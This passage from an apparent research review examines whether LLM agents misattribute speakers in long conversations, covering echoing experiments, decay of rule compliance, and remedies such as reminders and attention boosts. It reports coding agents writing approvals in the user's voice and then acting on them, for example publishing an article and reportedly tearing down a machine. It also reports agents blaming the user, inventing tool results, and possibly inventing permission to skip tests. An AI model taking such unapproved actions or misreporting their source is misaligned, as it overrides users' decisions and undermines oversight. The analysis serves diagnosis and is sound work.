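A later experiment changed only what the agents were told about who had spoken. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) paired a client who wanted to talk over a problem with a conversational responder. (This is not the Laban who studied requests that arrive in pieces.) The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine client-responder pairings, with up to 20 messages per conversation.

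In one condition, the client received the standard transcript with role labels. In the other, a program first converted the labels to the client's point of view, so that each message came from either SELF or PARTNER. If $s_k$ is the speaker of message $k$ and $c_k$ its text, the program gave agent $i$ the history

$$\big(\phi_i(s_k),\, c_k\big)_{k=1}^{t}, \qquad \phi_i(s) = \begin{cases}\text{SELF} & \text{if } s = i\\ \text{PARTNER} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

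The text and order of past messages stayed the same. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the standard transcript, depending on the pairing, and in none with the converted labels. A judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with converted labels, but the annotators rejected all of these verdicts, which is another reason for caution about echoing rates measured by a judge model.

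This is strong evidence that speaker labels can control echoing, but not that models lose track of correct labels. Luo and Laban suspect that the standard transcript was itself misleading. If two agents share one transcript with fixed "user" and "assistant" labels, one agent finds its partner's words under the assistant role and its own under the user role. A model that read those labels perfectly would continue in its partner's voice, because the harness had given that agent the wrong labels.

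But wrong labels can't explain all echoing. Many agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiments echoed even though each kept its own version of the history, with its own messages under the assistant role. The settings also differed. Luo and Laban told the responder to chat like a peer and avoid giving advice, so the client had no professional role to take over.

Their experiment also separates echoing from drift. During the conversation, they asked the client what it valued, how it coped with stress and what motivated it, and compared its answers with those from the start. The converted labels reduced the change in these answers, but mostly by a small amount, with effects ranging from 0.05 to 0.75 standard deviations and falling below 0.5 in seven of nine comparisons. If losing track of the speaker had caused most of the drift, labels that abolished echoing should have removed much more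 of it.

### Prohibitions and requirements

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested which kinds of instruction agents stop following in long sessions. In each of 4,416 trials across 12 models, an agent investigated a simulated fault in a web application. At turn 2, the user told it to read a policy file containing three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The user then kept telling the agent to continue, and at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 asked for a full report. A program checked the report against all eight rules.

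The best-known result comes from Mistral Large 3. It obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, yet it included the incident number every time. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. The results for individual rules, which exist for only four models, don't support so general a contrast. These are the percentages at turn 5 and turn 25, with 30 trials behind each:

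| Model | No bullet points | No code blocks | Incident number | Closing phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 → 20 | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 43 → 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Most of the decline in compliance involved the ban on bullet points. Compliance with the other three prohibitions, on headings, the first person and the word "however", was still at least 87% at turn 25 in every model. Qwen 3.5 mostly failed to follow one requirement from the start, while Nemotron followed requirements better as the session went on. Gemma 4 broke a rule in only 2 of its 363 trials, so long sessions of this kind don't always reduce compliance.

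For the remaining eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke any rule. Between turns 5 and 25, the share of reports that broke a rule rose from 3% to 47% in Llama-3.3-70B and fell from 10% to 3% in GPT-4.1.

### Tokens, turns and the model's own examples

Gamage also tried to find out what it is about a longer session that does the damage. In a second version of each trial, the agent received descriptions of 20 extra tools for managing cloud servers, which added about 10,000 tokens. In a third version, the extra descriptions were at least as long but concerned neutral monitoring tools. If $F_0$, $F_{\text{cloud}}$ and $F_{\text{neutral}}$ are the rates of broken rules in the three versions, the share of the harm that comes from the content of the cloud tools, as opposed to their bulk, is

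$$\frac{F_{\text{cloud}} - F_{\text{neutral}}}{F_{\text{cloud}} - F_0}$$

The share was 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 100% for Llama-3.3-70B. The cloud tools had raised the failure rate by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini and 7.3 in Llama, so neutral padding of similar length raised it by about 5 points in Gemini and not at all in Llama. Gamage ran this control on only these two models, and neither is among the four with results for individual rules.

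In another of Gamage's analyses, a regression over 4,004 trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted failure, while the number of turns made no difference once tokens were taken into account. This is consistent with dilution, but the token count also partly reflects the presence of the cloud tools, because at any given turn, trials with the tools had about 10,000 more tokens than trials without them. In the padding control, which separates the two, the amount of text had a much smaller effect than the regression suggests.

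Mistral's own results also fit the regression badly. From turn 10 on, the extra 10,000 tokens made hardly any difference to its use of bullet points:

| Turn of the report | 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance without extra tools | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Compliance with cloud tools | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |

With 30 trials per cell, gaps of 10 points could easily be due to chance. In the model with the most striking decline, compliance therefore followed the number of turns much more closely than the number of tokens.

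As a conversation gets longer, the context contains more of the model's own replies. Once Mistral has used bullet points at turn 10, that reply is in its context at turn 16 as an example to follow. The same process helps a model follow requirements, because a model that has put the incident number in ten replies has ten reminders to do it again. But obeying a prohibition adds no such reminders, so an office assistant that obeys the rule "never delete a file unless the user agrees" produces nothing in the history that would remind it of the rule.

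Gamage acknowledges this possibility but still favours dilution, arguing that if repetition sustained the requirements, models would have followed them consistently from turn 5, which Nemotron didn't. This objection is weak because a habit reinforced by the model's own earlier replies would take time to develop, and Nemotron's rise from 37% to 100% on the incident number fits that pattern. Replacing those replies with ones that obey every rule would test the idea, but Gamage leaves that for later work.

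The study also can't show whether models lose track of system text, although Gamage presents it as a warning about system prompts. The rules reached the model through a file, so they were tool text. Tool text has no authority of its own, but the user had asked the model to acknowledge the rules. A model that remembered where the rules came from might give them less weight than one that mistook them for the developer's.

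### What perfect role attribution would allow

Suppose a model always knew which role tag each message carried, however long the conversation. It could still produce nearly all of these results:

| Result | How it could happen without misattribution |
|---|---|
| The agent stops following its own system prompt (Li and colleagues) | It knows the rule is system text but gives it too little weight |
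| The agent picks up its partner's instruction (Li and colleagues) | It adapts to a style that it knows is the user's |
| The student shows fewer symptoms (Leins and colleagues) | It knows its part but plays it less strongly |
| The customer talks like a seller (Shekkizhar and colleagues) | It knows the other agent is the user and tries to serve that user |
| The client talks like its partner (Luo and Laban) | It trusts labels that are wrong |
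| Bullet points return (Gamage) | It copies replies that it knows are its own |

Misattribution could have contributed to any of them, and it remains possible in the case of the patient who credited the doctor with the patient's own readings. But any decline with length in these studies can be explained without it.

A case in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) is harder to explain this way. An agent had been acting under the name Paul. After a failure in the setup that normally ties the agent to this persona, it answered an ordinary greeting as if Paul were somebody else. The conversation still represented the persona, but the agent no longer connected it with itself. A model that recognised Paul's earlier messages as its own should have been able to make that connection. However, the setup failure caused the error, not the length of the history.

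An experimenter could test echoing agents directly by copying the conversation at the first message where the agent sounds like its partner, then asking the agent in the copy who is paying for the room and who made the last offer. Correct answers would show that the agent could still identify its role but had stopped playing it. If the agent gave wrong answers, and gave them more often after neutral small talk was added, that would be evidence that the conversation's length made it lose track of who was who.

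## Reports from deployed assistants and coding agents

Users of coding agents have reported a failure that resembles misattribution more closely than any failure in the dialogue experiments. The agent writes a message in the user's voice, treats it as the user's instruction and acts on it. Several reports include transcripts, so there is little doubt that this happens. It's less clear whether the model or the harness is at fault, and there is very little evidence for the claim that long sessions cause it.

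### Approvals that nobody typed

*The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from January. In the first, Dwyer asked Claude Code for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed five typos, wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the second, Claude asked whether to repeat a search for cheap flights. It then answered its own question, saying that this was enough and adding "I'll check Skyscanner manually" for the missing routes, as if Dwyer were writing.

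In April, Dwyer passed on a similar case from Reddit. Claude had written "Tear down the H100 too", an instruction to get rid of a machine with an expensive AI chip, and then claimed that the instruction came from the user. Dwyer's post also publicised the incident in which Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" while converting a program from Haskell to Clojure for Janus, who describes the project in *Translating non-trivial codebases with Claude*. Claude then wrote a separate reply in Janus's name, telling itself to go ahead and praising its progress. Dwyer's summary suggests only that Claude took its own question for a yes.

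*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes sessions in which Claude Code ran in a loop to check on training runs while nobody was typing. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message that began with "Human:" and then acted on it, for instance by changing how it monitored the runs. One example came from Claude Opus 4.6 and another from Opus 4.7.

The prefix suggests that the model may have produced these messages by continuing a transcript. Anthropic's documentation shows that an older interface opened the user's turn with "Human:" on a new line. A model that had learned from conversations in this format could produce the prefix itself.

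### One exchange, step by step

A comment under the LessWrong post gives the clearest step-by-step account, from a session with Opus 4.6 at the end of March. Claude finished some work and asked whether to commit it (save it to the project's version history) and update CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. The user didn't answer, and a notice then appeared that a background agent had completed an experiment.

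The next text was "Yes, please commit", followed by a request to change the default opponent for later experiments. Claude had asked only whether to update the file, so the invented reply also contained a specific decision that the user had never made. Claude then read a file, and the user interrupted with "Uhhh.... I didn't type that". Claude answered that the message had appeared to come from the user, that it would disregard it, and that it hadn't changed anything.

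In the user's terminal, the invented reply has the same bullet as Claude's own messages, while the user's real message is marked with a different symbol. This suggests that the program didn't record the reply as the user's input, but it isn't conclusive, because the display can differ from the text sent to the model.

Claude's change of mind is weak evidence about what it had perceived. The user had flatly denied writing the message, and a cooperative model would probably accept that denial however the message was tagged. Dwyer, by contrast, had only asked a question, and Claude blamed Dwyer. Claude may have responded differently because of the two users' wording.

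### Four explanations

Dwyer first thought that the harness labels the model's internal reasoning as user text. If so, Claude reads its tags correctly when it attributes that text to the user. But the invented messages don't sound like reasoning, which usually refers to the user in the third person. A harness could also mislabel text that the model wrote for a subagent, an agent that takes instructions from the first, and Dwyer suspected that Claude was using subagents more at the time. That might explain "Please deploy", but probably not "That's enough, thanks!", which answers a question Claude had just written to Dwyer.

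Another possibility is that the harness sends its own notices as user messages. When a background task finishes, the harness may give the model a new turn even though the user has said nothing. If the model has just asked a question, the notice appears under the user tag where the answer would be. This would explain the timing of the March exchange, and Janus also reported that background commands had finished between the question and the invented answer. It wouldn't explain the words "Yes, please commit", which wouldn't appear in a notice that an experiment has finished.

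Those words most likely come from the model. A language model can write the user's next line as well as its own, and it normally stops by producing a special token that ends its turn. If it writes "Human:" as ordinary text, the harness may not detect the supposed new turn, and the model can go on to follow any instructions it has just written.

*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) describes a related pattern. When one of several parallel tool calls fails and the harness cancels the rest, Opus 4.8 sometimes invents the missing results. In one report, it also invented a user instruction. The model may similarly invent an answer when a question goes unanswered. The article relies on other users' reports, and its author sells a handbook on such failures.

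Finally, the model may attribute its own invented message to the user even though the message is correctly tagged as the assistant's, perhaps because it reads like a user message. The probing studies didn't test this case, but Ye and colleagues' finding that wording can outweigh tags makes it plausible.

Saved copies of what the harness sent and what the model wrote could separate these explanations:

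| Explanation | What the saved copies should contain |
|---|---|
| The harness misfiles the model's text | The model writes the text as reasoning or for another recipient, and the harness sends it back under the user tag |
| The harness sends notices as user messages | A notice under the user tag comes just before the fault |
| The model writes the user's turn | The invented message first appears in the model's output |
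| The model misreads correct tags | The invented message has an assistant tag, and the model still credits the user |

More than one explanation may apply to the same incident. The reports fit a sequence in which a notice gives the model a turn it didn't expect, the model fills that turn with the answer it was expecting, and it then judges who wrote the answer more by the wording than by the tag. Only the last step is misattribution. It happens right after the model writes the text, so it doesn't require a long context.

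A LessWrong commenter raised the more worrying possibility that a model could invent a user's permission to skip a test, and so no longer have to choose between obeying and taking a shortcut. Most of the invented messages in these reports do approve the next step or end the task. But users are more likely to notice an invented approval than an invented request for extra care, as Dwyer also suspected, so the published cases can't show which kind is more common.

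### Two faults in one Cursor session

Staff at Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, examined the cause of one reported case. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), a user of Opus 4.7 described a session from May in which the agent offered options A, B and C. A message choosing B then appeared, with "Human:", a date and time, and the tags that Cursor puts around a user's request. The user hadn't sent it, but the agent responded to it. An instruction to continue an interrupted response also kept appearing.

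Staff confirmed two faults. The editor added the "continue" message even when the previous reply was complete. This fault was entirely in the harness, and nothing in the model's input indicated that the user hadn't sent the message. The model also repeated the prompt's tags in its output, and because the editor didn't neutralise them, they could look like a real user message. Together, the faults caused a loop of expensive requests that used up part of the user's paid allowance.

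Staff later wrote that the harness's false "continue" messages should be much less common in newer versions, but that they were still tracking the invented user messages. Fixing the first problem evidently didn't fix the second. The case also shows that invented user messages occur outside Claude Code, although the model was again one of Anthropic's.

### Notices that arrive as user messages

According to AWS's guide *Mid-conversation system messages*, Opus 4.8 was the first Opus model to support system messages within a conversation. Developers could previously supply system instructions only in a field ahead of the whole conversation. When a background job finished in an Opus 4.6 or 4.7 session, the harness therefore couldn't announce it in a new system message.

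One developer counted what Claude Code had stored under the user role in 88 sessions. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) reports that 15,009 of 17,305 entries (86.7%) contained material no human had typed. It also notes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stores tool output separately.

The percentage overstates the problem for the model, because 14,960 of those entries were tool results, which have their own marker inside the user message. The other 49 contained other text from the harness. There may have been more such entries, because the developer's filter searched for only three kinds of marker and would have counted a notice without any of them as possible human input.

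Anthropic has since fixed two faults of this kind. It wrote in a June 2026 release note that Claude Code had been treating messages from scheduled tasks and from other programs as keyboard input. After the fix, such messages could no longer approve a pending action. A harness with this fault can treat a scheduled message as the user's consent even if the model makes no error.

Anthropic's July note is closer to the reported cases. Notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to stop the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This supports the idea that the notices trigger the failure and that the approval is invented. Anthropic gives no failure rate before or after the change, so how well the new wording works is unknown.

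Adding an explanation to a wrongly tagged message may not stop a model from misattributing it. In *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages*, Syraxius was adapting vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, to newer versions of Claude Code that send system messages mid-conversation. When Syraxius converted these into labelled user messages, the models began to discuss the contents as if Syraxius had said them, and further labels didn't help much. Leaving them in place as system messages also went badly, but moving them to the top worked. The test was informal and reported no counts or model names, but it suggests that models can go by a user tag even when the text contradicts it.

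Newer Claude models accept system messages during a conversation, but Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may treat a system message right after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it. Anthropic attributes this to training against malicious instructions in tool results. By Anthropic's account, then, these models can misjudge a correctly tagged message because of its position rather than the length of the conversation.

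For most other models, Anthropic suggests that a harness can send what the user types during a task as a system message. The user's words then have a system tag, and only the text ("The user sent the following message") identifies their source. Where harnesses place text also keeps changing. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) moved text from mods (extensions to Claude Code) out of system messages and back into the user's turn. Two reports of the same symptom may therefore come from quite different set-ups, even with the same model.

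### A harness fault that looked like a failing model

In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude had become worse at coding. In a postmortem of 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products. On 4 March, Claude Code began using less reasoning by default. On 26 March, an update introduced a bug that kept deleting old reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic told the models to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. This instruction contributed to the worse coding, and one evaluation later found a 3% drop from it.

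Claude itself hadn't changed, and the API, which developers use to access the models directly, was unaffected. Users couldn't have worked this out from the symptoms. Anthropic's staff and tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and finding the cause of the missing reasoning took over a week.

That bug also shows how a fault in the harness can look like an effect of length. A session that has sat idle for an hour has often been open for a long time, and with this bug, the session got worse after the idle period as the model lost more and more of its reasons for earlier decisions. A user could easily have blamed the length of the conversation.

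The postmortem doesn't mention invented or misattributed user messages, and the three changes can't explain all of the reports. Dwyer's first cases came in January, before any of the changes. The Cursor session took place in late May, after Anthropic had reversed all three, and it ran in another company's harness. But the March exchange happened during the reasoning bug, and the bug may have contributed if the session had been idle.

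*Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card (its safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a dramatic reduction in "hallucinated inputs". If that category includes invented user messages, the reduction with a new model suggests that the model itself, probably to a large extent, was producing them. But the category could also refer to invented files or tool results.

### Does it happen near the context limit?

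In an update to the April post, Dwyer noted that in readers' reports the failure seemed to happen in the "Dumb Zone", when a conversation approaches the limit of its context window. These users' impressions are the main evidence from deployed agents that length matters. Nobody has published a count that includes long sessions without the failure.

Without such a count, the pattern could appear even if length had no effect. Suppose that the chance of an invented message is $p$ on every turn. The chance of at least one in a session of $n$ turns is

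$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each turn has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a misattribution, regardless of context size, the chance of at least one is 2% in a 20-turn session and 39% in a 500-turn session. Most of the sessions users complain about could therefore be long ones just because long sessions contain more turns. To show that the model gets worse as the context grows, one would have to divide the number of misattributions at each context size by the total number of turns at that size and find that the rate rises.

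Even if the rate rises in longer sessions, length might not be the cause. Agents in long sessions may have more background tasks running, and so receive more notices while a question is waiting for an answer. Harnesses also rewrite long histories, and a summary can leave out who made a statement. Since October 2026, for example, Claude Code in VS Code and the desktop app has prepared summaries of idle conversations with more than 200,000 tokens, according to Anthropic. A fair comparison would match turns on open questions, notices and summaries, so that only the length of the session differed.

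Comparing runs with different window sizes is another way to test what causes the fault. A conversation of 150,000 tokens fills three quarters of a 200,000-token window but only 15% of a million-token one. A larger window should delay the fault if it is caused by nearness to the limit, for instance because of what the harness does there, but should make no difference if it is caused by the number of tokens.

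The individual reports give the claim little support. Janus was using Opus 4.6 after a million-token window had become the default, and the conversion took about an hour. That may have left most of the window empty, although Janus gives no token count. Dwyer saw the fault several times in one day and then not again for months. A temporary change in the software or in how Dwyer was using it would explain this pattern better than length, unless all of Dwyer's long sessions were on that day.

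### The records that would settle it

The most useful record is the exact request that the harness sent before the fault, including every role tag, together with the model's raw output. An on-screen transcript isn't enough, because the harness may hide or relabel text. Investigators would also need a separate record of what the user typed, because Claude Code's "user" entries contain a lot of other text. To test whether length matters, they would need the token count at every turn and a record of each time the harness cut or summarised the history.

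The model's own account can't replace these records. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, therealjhuber describes how Claude reported finding malicious instructions in some files. The user chose to investigate, then asked whether the instructions were real. Claude replied that it had invented them and that a search of the files had found no match. Claude had run that search itself, so a careful investigator would repeat it. The agent must also not be able to alter the records. The July release in which Anthropic reworded its notices also added a rule that blocks tampering with session transcripts in Claude Code's automatic mode.

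Some unapproved actions don't involve misattribution. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes a passage from Claude Code's system prompt in which the agent is told that the user can't answer questions during a task and that asking "Shall I…?" will block the work. An agent that commits changes without permission under this instruction may not have mistaken anything for the user's approval. Its action would count as misattribution only if there were a record of an invented approval or a statement crediting the user with one.

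An investigator with a saved request could also rerun it many times, with and without changes. Removing the notice, or giving it a system tag where the model allows one, would show how much the notice contributes to the error. Rewriting "Yes, please commit" in Claude's usual style, while keeping the same decision and assistant tag, would test the effect of wording. Adding neutral text earlier in the history, while leaving the final exchange unchanged, would test the effect of length. If the model then invented approvals more often, or more often credited the user with an approval already in its own message, length would be contributing.

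## Trials of reminders and stronger role marking

Developers can try to fix a failing agent without knowing why it fails, by restating an instruction so that it is recent again (re-grounding), increasing the attention it gets, or marking the roles in the text more clearly. Most trials of these fixes measured compliance, which can improve even if role attribution doesn't. For example, if a developer repeats the rule "never delete a file unless the user agrees" right before the assistant replies, the assistant may follow it more often but still wrongly attribute it to the user.

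### Repeating the instruction

Li and colleagues, whose paired chatbots drifted from their system prompts, tried the simplest remedy, repeating the system prompt, on LLaMA2-70B-chat. Their program inserted another copy before each user message with a set probability. Repetition worked better in the later turns than two other remedies when all three reduced general ability by a similar amount.

Attention dilution suggests why. Suppose attention is uniform and each round of conversation adds $r$ tokens plus a new copy of a $P$-token system prompt. The copies together then keep a $P/(P+r)$ share of attention however long the conversation gets, whereas the share of a single copy would keep shrinking. But repeating a 1,000-token prompt for 50 rounds uses 50,000 tokens of context.

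Li and colleagues also looked for side effects by asking questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, partway through the conversations. For all three remedies, the model's score fell more as the remedy got stronger. The trial used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings, and measured only compliance.

Gamage also recommends repetition but did not test it. None of the three versions of the experiment included a reminder, although the paper's abstract presents repetition as restoring compliance. Gamage suggests restating prohibitions before a model's "safe turn depth", the turn at which compliance with a rule drops below 50%. For the ban on bullet points, this is 10.6 turns for Mistral Large 3 and 7.1 for Qwen 3.5.

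These numbers are poor guides to when a reminder is due. At the "safe" depth, half of the reports already break the rule. Gamage also defines the depth using the sessions with 20 extra cloud tools, but the figure for Qwen matches only the sessions without them. With the tools, Qwen obeyed the ban in 10% of reports at turn 5, so a reminder at turn 7 would come too late. A reminder also leaves the model's earlier bullet points in the context. If the model is copying its own replies, those bullet points would work against the reminder.

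*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household planning, tested restated rules. It gave agents tasks such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit, with about 41 hidden rules per task in the main setting. An agent learned of a rule only by proposing a plan that broke it. If it suggested an iron, for example, the simulated user might reply that there was no iron at home. Across ten models, agents committed about 0.8 violations per task of rules they had already been told.

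The researchers then added a tracker that appended every rule revealed so far to the model's input at each turn. The share of tasks that ended in a plan obeying all the rules typically rose by 5% to 15%, but the share whose plan was also safe and effective rose by less than 3% for three of the four models tested. This suggests that losing track of the rules was a problem for these agents but not the main reason they failed.

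Adding other text to the context could make agents less likely to follow the rules. When Liu and colleagues gave the agents comments on the quality of failed plans, accuracy rose by around 10%, but the share of plans that obeyed the rules fell by roughly 40% in two open-weight models and 20% in two commercial ones. They suspect that the models prioritized the newest message. A reminder that repeats only some rules might similarly reduce compliance with the rest. All of these results concern compliance. The simulated user announced every rule, and the researchers didn't score whether the agent knew whose rule it was.

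### Increasing attention to the system prompt

A harness that runs its own model can strengthen the system prompt without adding text. Li and colleagues did this with a method they call split-softmax. Let $\pi$ be the share of a head's attention that falls on the system prompt, and $w_i$ the weight of token $i$. Split-softmax replaces each weight with

$$w_i' = \begin{cases}\pi^{k-1}\, w_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\pi^{k}}{1-\pi}\, w_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

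where $k$ is a number between 0 and 1. The weights still add up to 1, and the prompt's share becomes $\pi^k$. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 10% becomes 32%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%. The share still falls as the conversation grows, but more slowly. If the original share falls as $1/t$, the new one falls as $1/t^k$.

The other method in the comparison, classifier-free guidance, runs the model twice, once with the system prompt and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions for the next token:

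$$\log \hat p = \log p_{\text{without}} + \gamma\,(\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}})$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the ordinary model, and larger values give the system prompt more influence.

Li and colleagues compared the methods at settings that lowered the MMLU score by about the same amount. Guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly after that, probably because both runs of the model include the same earlier replies, so the system prompt makes less and less difference between them. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation and worse later, as one would expect if repetition holds the prompt's share constant and split-softmax only slows its decline. Overall, split-softmax gave equal or better compliance for the same loss on MMLU and used no context space.

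Split-softmax doesn't require the model to recognise system text, because the program specifies which tokens get more attention. It also keeps the proportions within the prompt the same, so if one uninformative token at the start was getting most of the prompt's attention, it also gets most of the increase. Better compliance under split-softmax is therefore not evidence of better role attribution.

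### A boost that grows with length

The bonus that Xiang added to the prompt's attention scores to test for dilution can also serve as a remedy. If the text so far has $n$ tokens and the prompt has $P$, the bonus is

$$s \ln \frac{n}{P}$$

where $s$ sets the strength. When attention is uniform and the text is much longer than the prompt, this has nearly the same effect as split-softmax with $k = 1 - s$.

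In the small model Pythia-160m, a moderate boost ($s = 0.5$) lowered the fading exponent in the last measured layer from 0.65 to 0.48 and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2.6%. At $s = 1$, the strength used in the dilution test, perplexity rose by 16.1%. Fitting the bonus to each attention head separately raised perplexity by at least 140%, too much for practical use.

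Xiang then tested compliance in two small chat models whose system prompt told them to answer only in French. In single replies of 2,048 tokens, a boost of $s = 0.5$ raised the share of replies entirely in French from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

The boost also made Qwen2.5-1.5B write about the instruction itself. The share of its replies that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, because Xiang had forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. (Xiang calls this "instruction echo", but it has nothing to do with an agent echoing its partner.)

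A more natural test had eight turns, in which an English-speaking user kept asking for the next chapter of a story. Xiang compared each growing boost with a constant one of the same average size:

| Boost | French in late turns | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81–87% | 78% |
| Growing, s = 0.1 | 90% | 84% |
| Constant, same average | 94% | 84% |
| Growing, s = 0.25 | 96% | 91% |
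| Constant, same average | 94% | 88% |

The late turns are the last three in the conversations with a boost, and all turns after the first in those without. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so the gap between 78% and 91% is four conversations. Xiang describes the differences as trends and concludes that extra attention helps, but that increasing it as the conversation gets longer gives no clear advantage.

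That conclusion may not hold for much longer conversations. At $s = 0.25$, a tenfold increase in length adds only 0.58 to the attention scores, so a growing boost and a constant one are nearly the same over eight turns but would differ more over 100,000 tokens. Xiang measured only the language of the replies, which shows whether the model followed the system prompt but not whether it identified the prompt as system text.

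### A separate store for standing instructions

Users also give standing instructions, such as "keep all your replies under 200 words", and these end up buried in the conversation. In *Rhea*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses keyword rules and a small classifier to detect such instructions in each user message. The system copies them into a store and places the store at the front of the context on every later turn.

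In the rest of the conversation, Rhea compresses each of the model's past replies into eight vectors but never compresses the user's messages. It then compares each old turn with the new question and, depending on how closely they match, includes the turn in full, includes it with the reply compressed, or leaves it out.

Hong and colleagues tested Rhea on Mistral-7B, with GPT-4 scoring the answers out of 10. In conversations averaging over 60 turns, answers scored 7.36 with Rhea and 6.32 with the plain full history, and Rhea increased response time from 27.3 to 29.1 seconds. In two-turn conversations, Rhea made no real difference (8.49 compared with 8.54).

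How much of the gain comes from the store? The results on a test of standing instructions help to separate its effect from that of the compression:

| Version | Adherence score |
|---|---|
| Plain full history | 5.76 |
| Store, with the model's replies in full | 6.63 |
| No store, replies compressed | 7.37 |
| No store, replies compressed, unrelated turns left out | 1.95 |
| Store, with the model's replies removed | 7.89 |
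| Complete system | 8.18 |

The drop from 8.18 to 1.95 without the store, which Hong and colleagues emphasise, mainly shows that the filter is dangerous on its own. An instruction such as "start every reply with the letter O" has little in common with a question about sport, so the filter discards it. The closest test of the store alone keeps all the replies in, and it scores only 0.87 points higher than the plain history. Removing the model's own replies adds another 1.26. This supports the idea that models break standing rules partly by copying their own earlier text, which a reminder doesn't remove.

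The store can also blur who said what. In a test with equal numbers of standing instructions and ordinary messages, the classifier caught 89% of the instructions, but only 62% of the messages it flagged were instructions. Hong and colleagues chose this trade-off because a missed instruction harms compliance far more than a false alarm does. False alarms may matter more for roles, because they move passing remarks to the front of the context, where system text normally goes, and at least one model, gpt-oss-20b, tends to represent opening text as system text. An office assistant that stored a user's "yes, delete it" about one old report could later read it as standing permission. Rhea's tests measured answer quality and compliance, so they wouldn't detect such an error.

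### Making the agent state its role

An agent can also restate its own role. Shekkizhar and colleagues required agents to write every reply in two fields, "role", a short description of who they were, and "message", the reply itself. The program passed only the message to the other agent. In 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models, across hotel bookings, car sales and industrial supplies, echoing fell to 9%.

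The 9% echo rate in this trial isn't directly comparable with the averages of 33% and 38% for models with and without reasoning, because those averages include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed most of the time. Shekkizhar and colleagues left the Gemini models out of this trial because those models couldn't combine tools with the required format. Some of the remaining models, such as GPT-5, rarely echoed to begin with. The reduction for the tested models was still large, but smaller than a drop from 38% to 9%.

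The format may work because the model writes its role, such as "customer looking for a hotel room", in a field just before each message. The description is therefore only a few tokens away when the message begins, whether at turn 2 or turn 200. The field also gives the model a chance to establish its role before the point where it tends to write a polite closing line. But the format alone might have moved the model away from its usual chat habits. A control with an irrelevant first field, such as the date, would separate the two explanations.

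The 9% figure measures behaviour, as judged by GPT-4o, but the role field could also be used to test attribution. An agent that wrote "customer" and then offered to confirm the booking would have identified its role but failed to act on it, while one that wrote "hotel booking assistant" would have mistaken its role.

### Reminders under a false tag

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried a reminder that failed. Every few turns, the program added a heading and the agent's identity instruction to the agent's last message in the history. For a customer agent, the added text included "You are a customer agent." The agents began to write this text into their own replies, where the other party could see it. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that role confusion often increased.

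A model that reads role tags correctly could easily produce this result. The added text stood under the assistant tag, so the history showed the agent regularly ending its messages that way. The wording made the problem worse, because "you are a customer agent" describes the hotel when it appears in a message from the customer to the hotel. In the two-field format, by contrast, the model writes the role description itself, so the assistant tag correctly identifies who wrote it.

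The same problem arises when a harness puts a reminder under the user role, which for many models has been the only convenient place to put one during a conversation. The reminder is recent, but its tag falsely marks it as coming from the user. Suppose the office assistant has asked, "Shall I delete the holiday video?", and the harness inserts "Remember to finish freeing up disk space." The reminder appears where the user's answer should be, so the assistant may take it as approval and delete the video, even if it reads every tag correctly.

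Frequent reminders also make the user tag a less reliable sign that the user wrote a message. In an agent run of 200 steps with one user request and a reminder every ten steps, the harness would write 20 of the 21 messages under the user tag. A system rule outranks anything the user says, but a reminder that repeats it under the user tag has only the user's authority, and under OpenAI's rules a later user message can supersede it. The original rule still applies, provided that the model gives it priority over the more recent copy.

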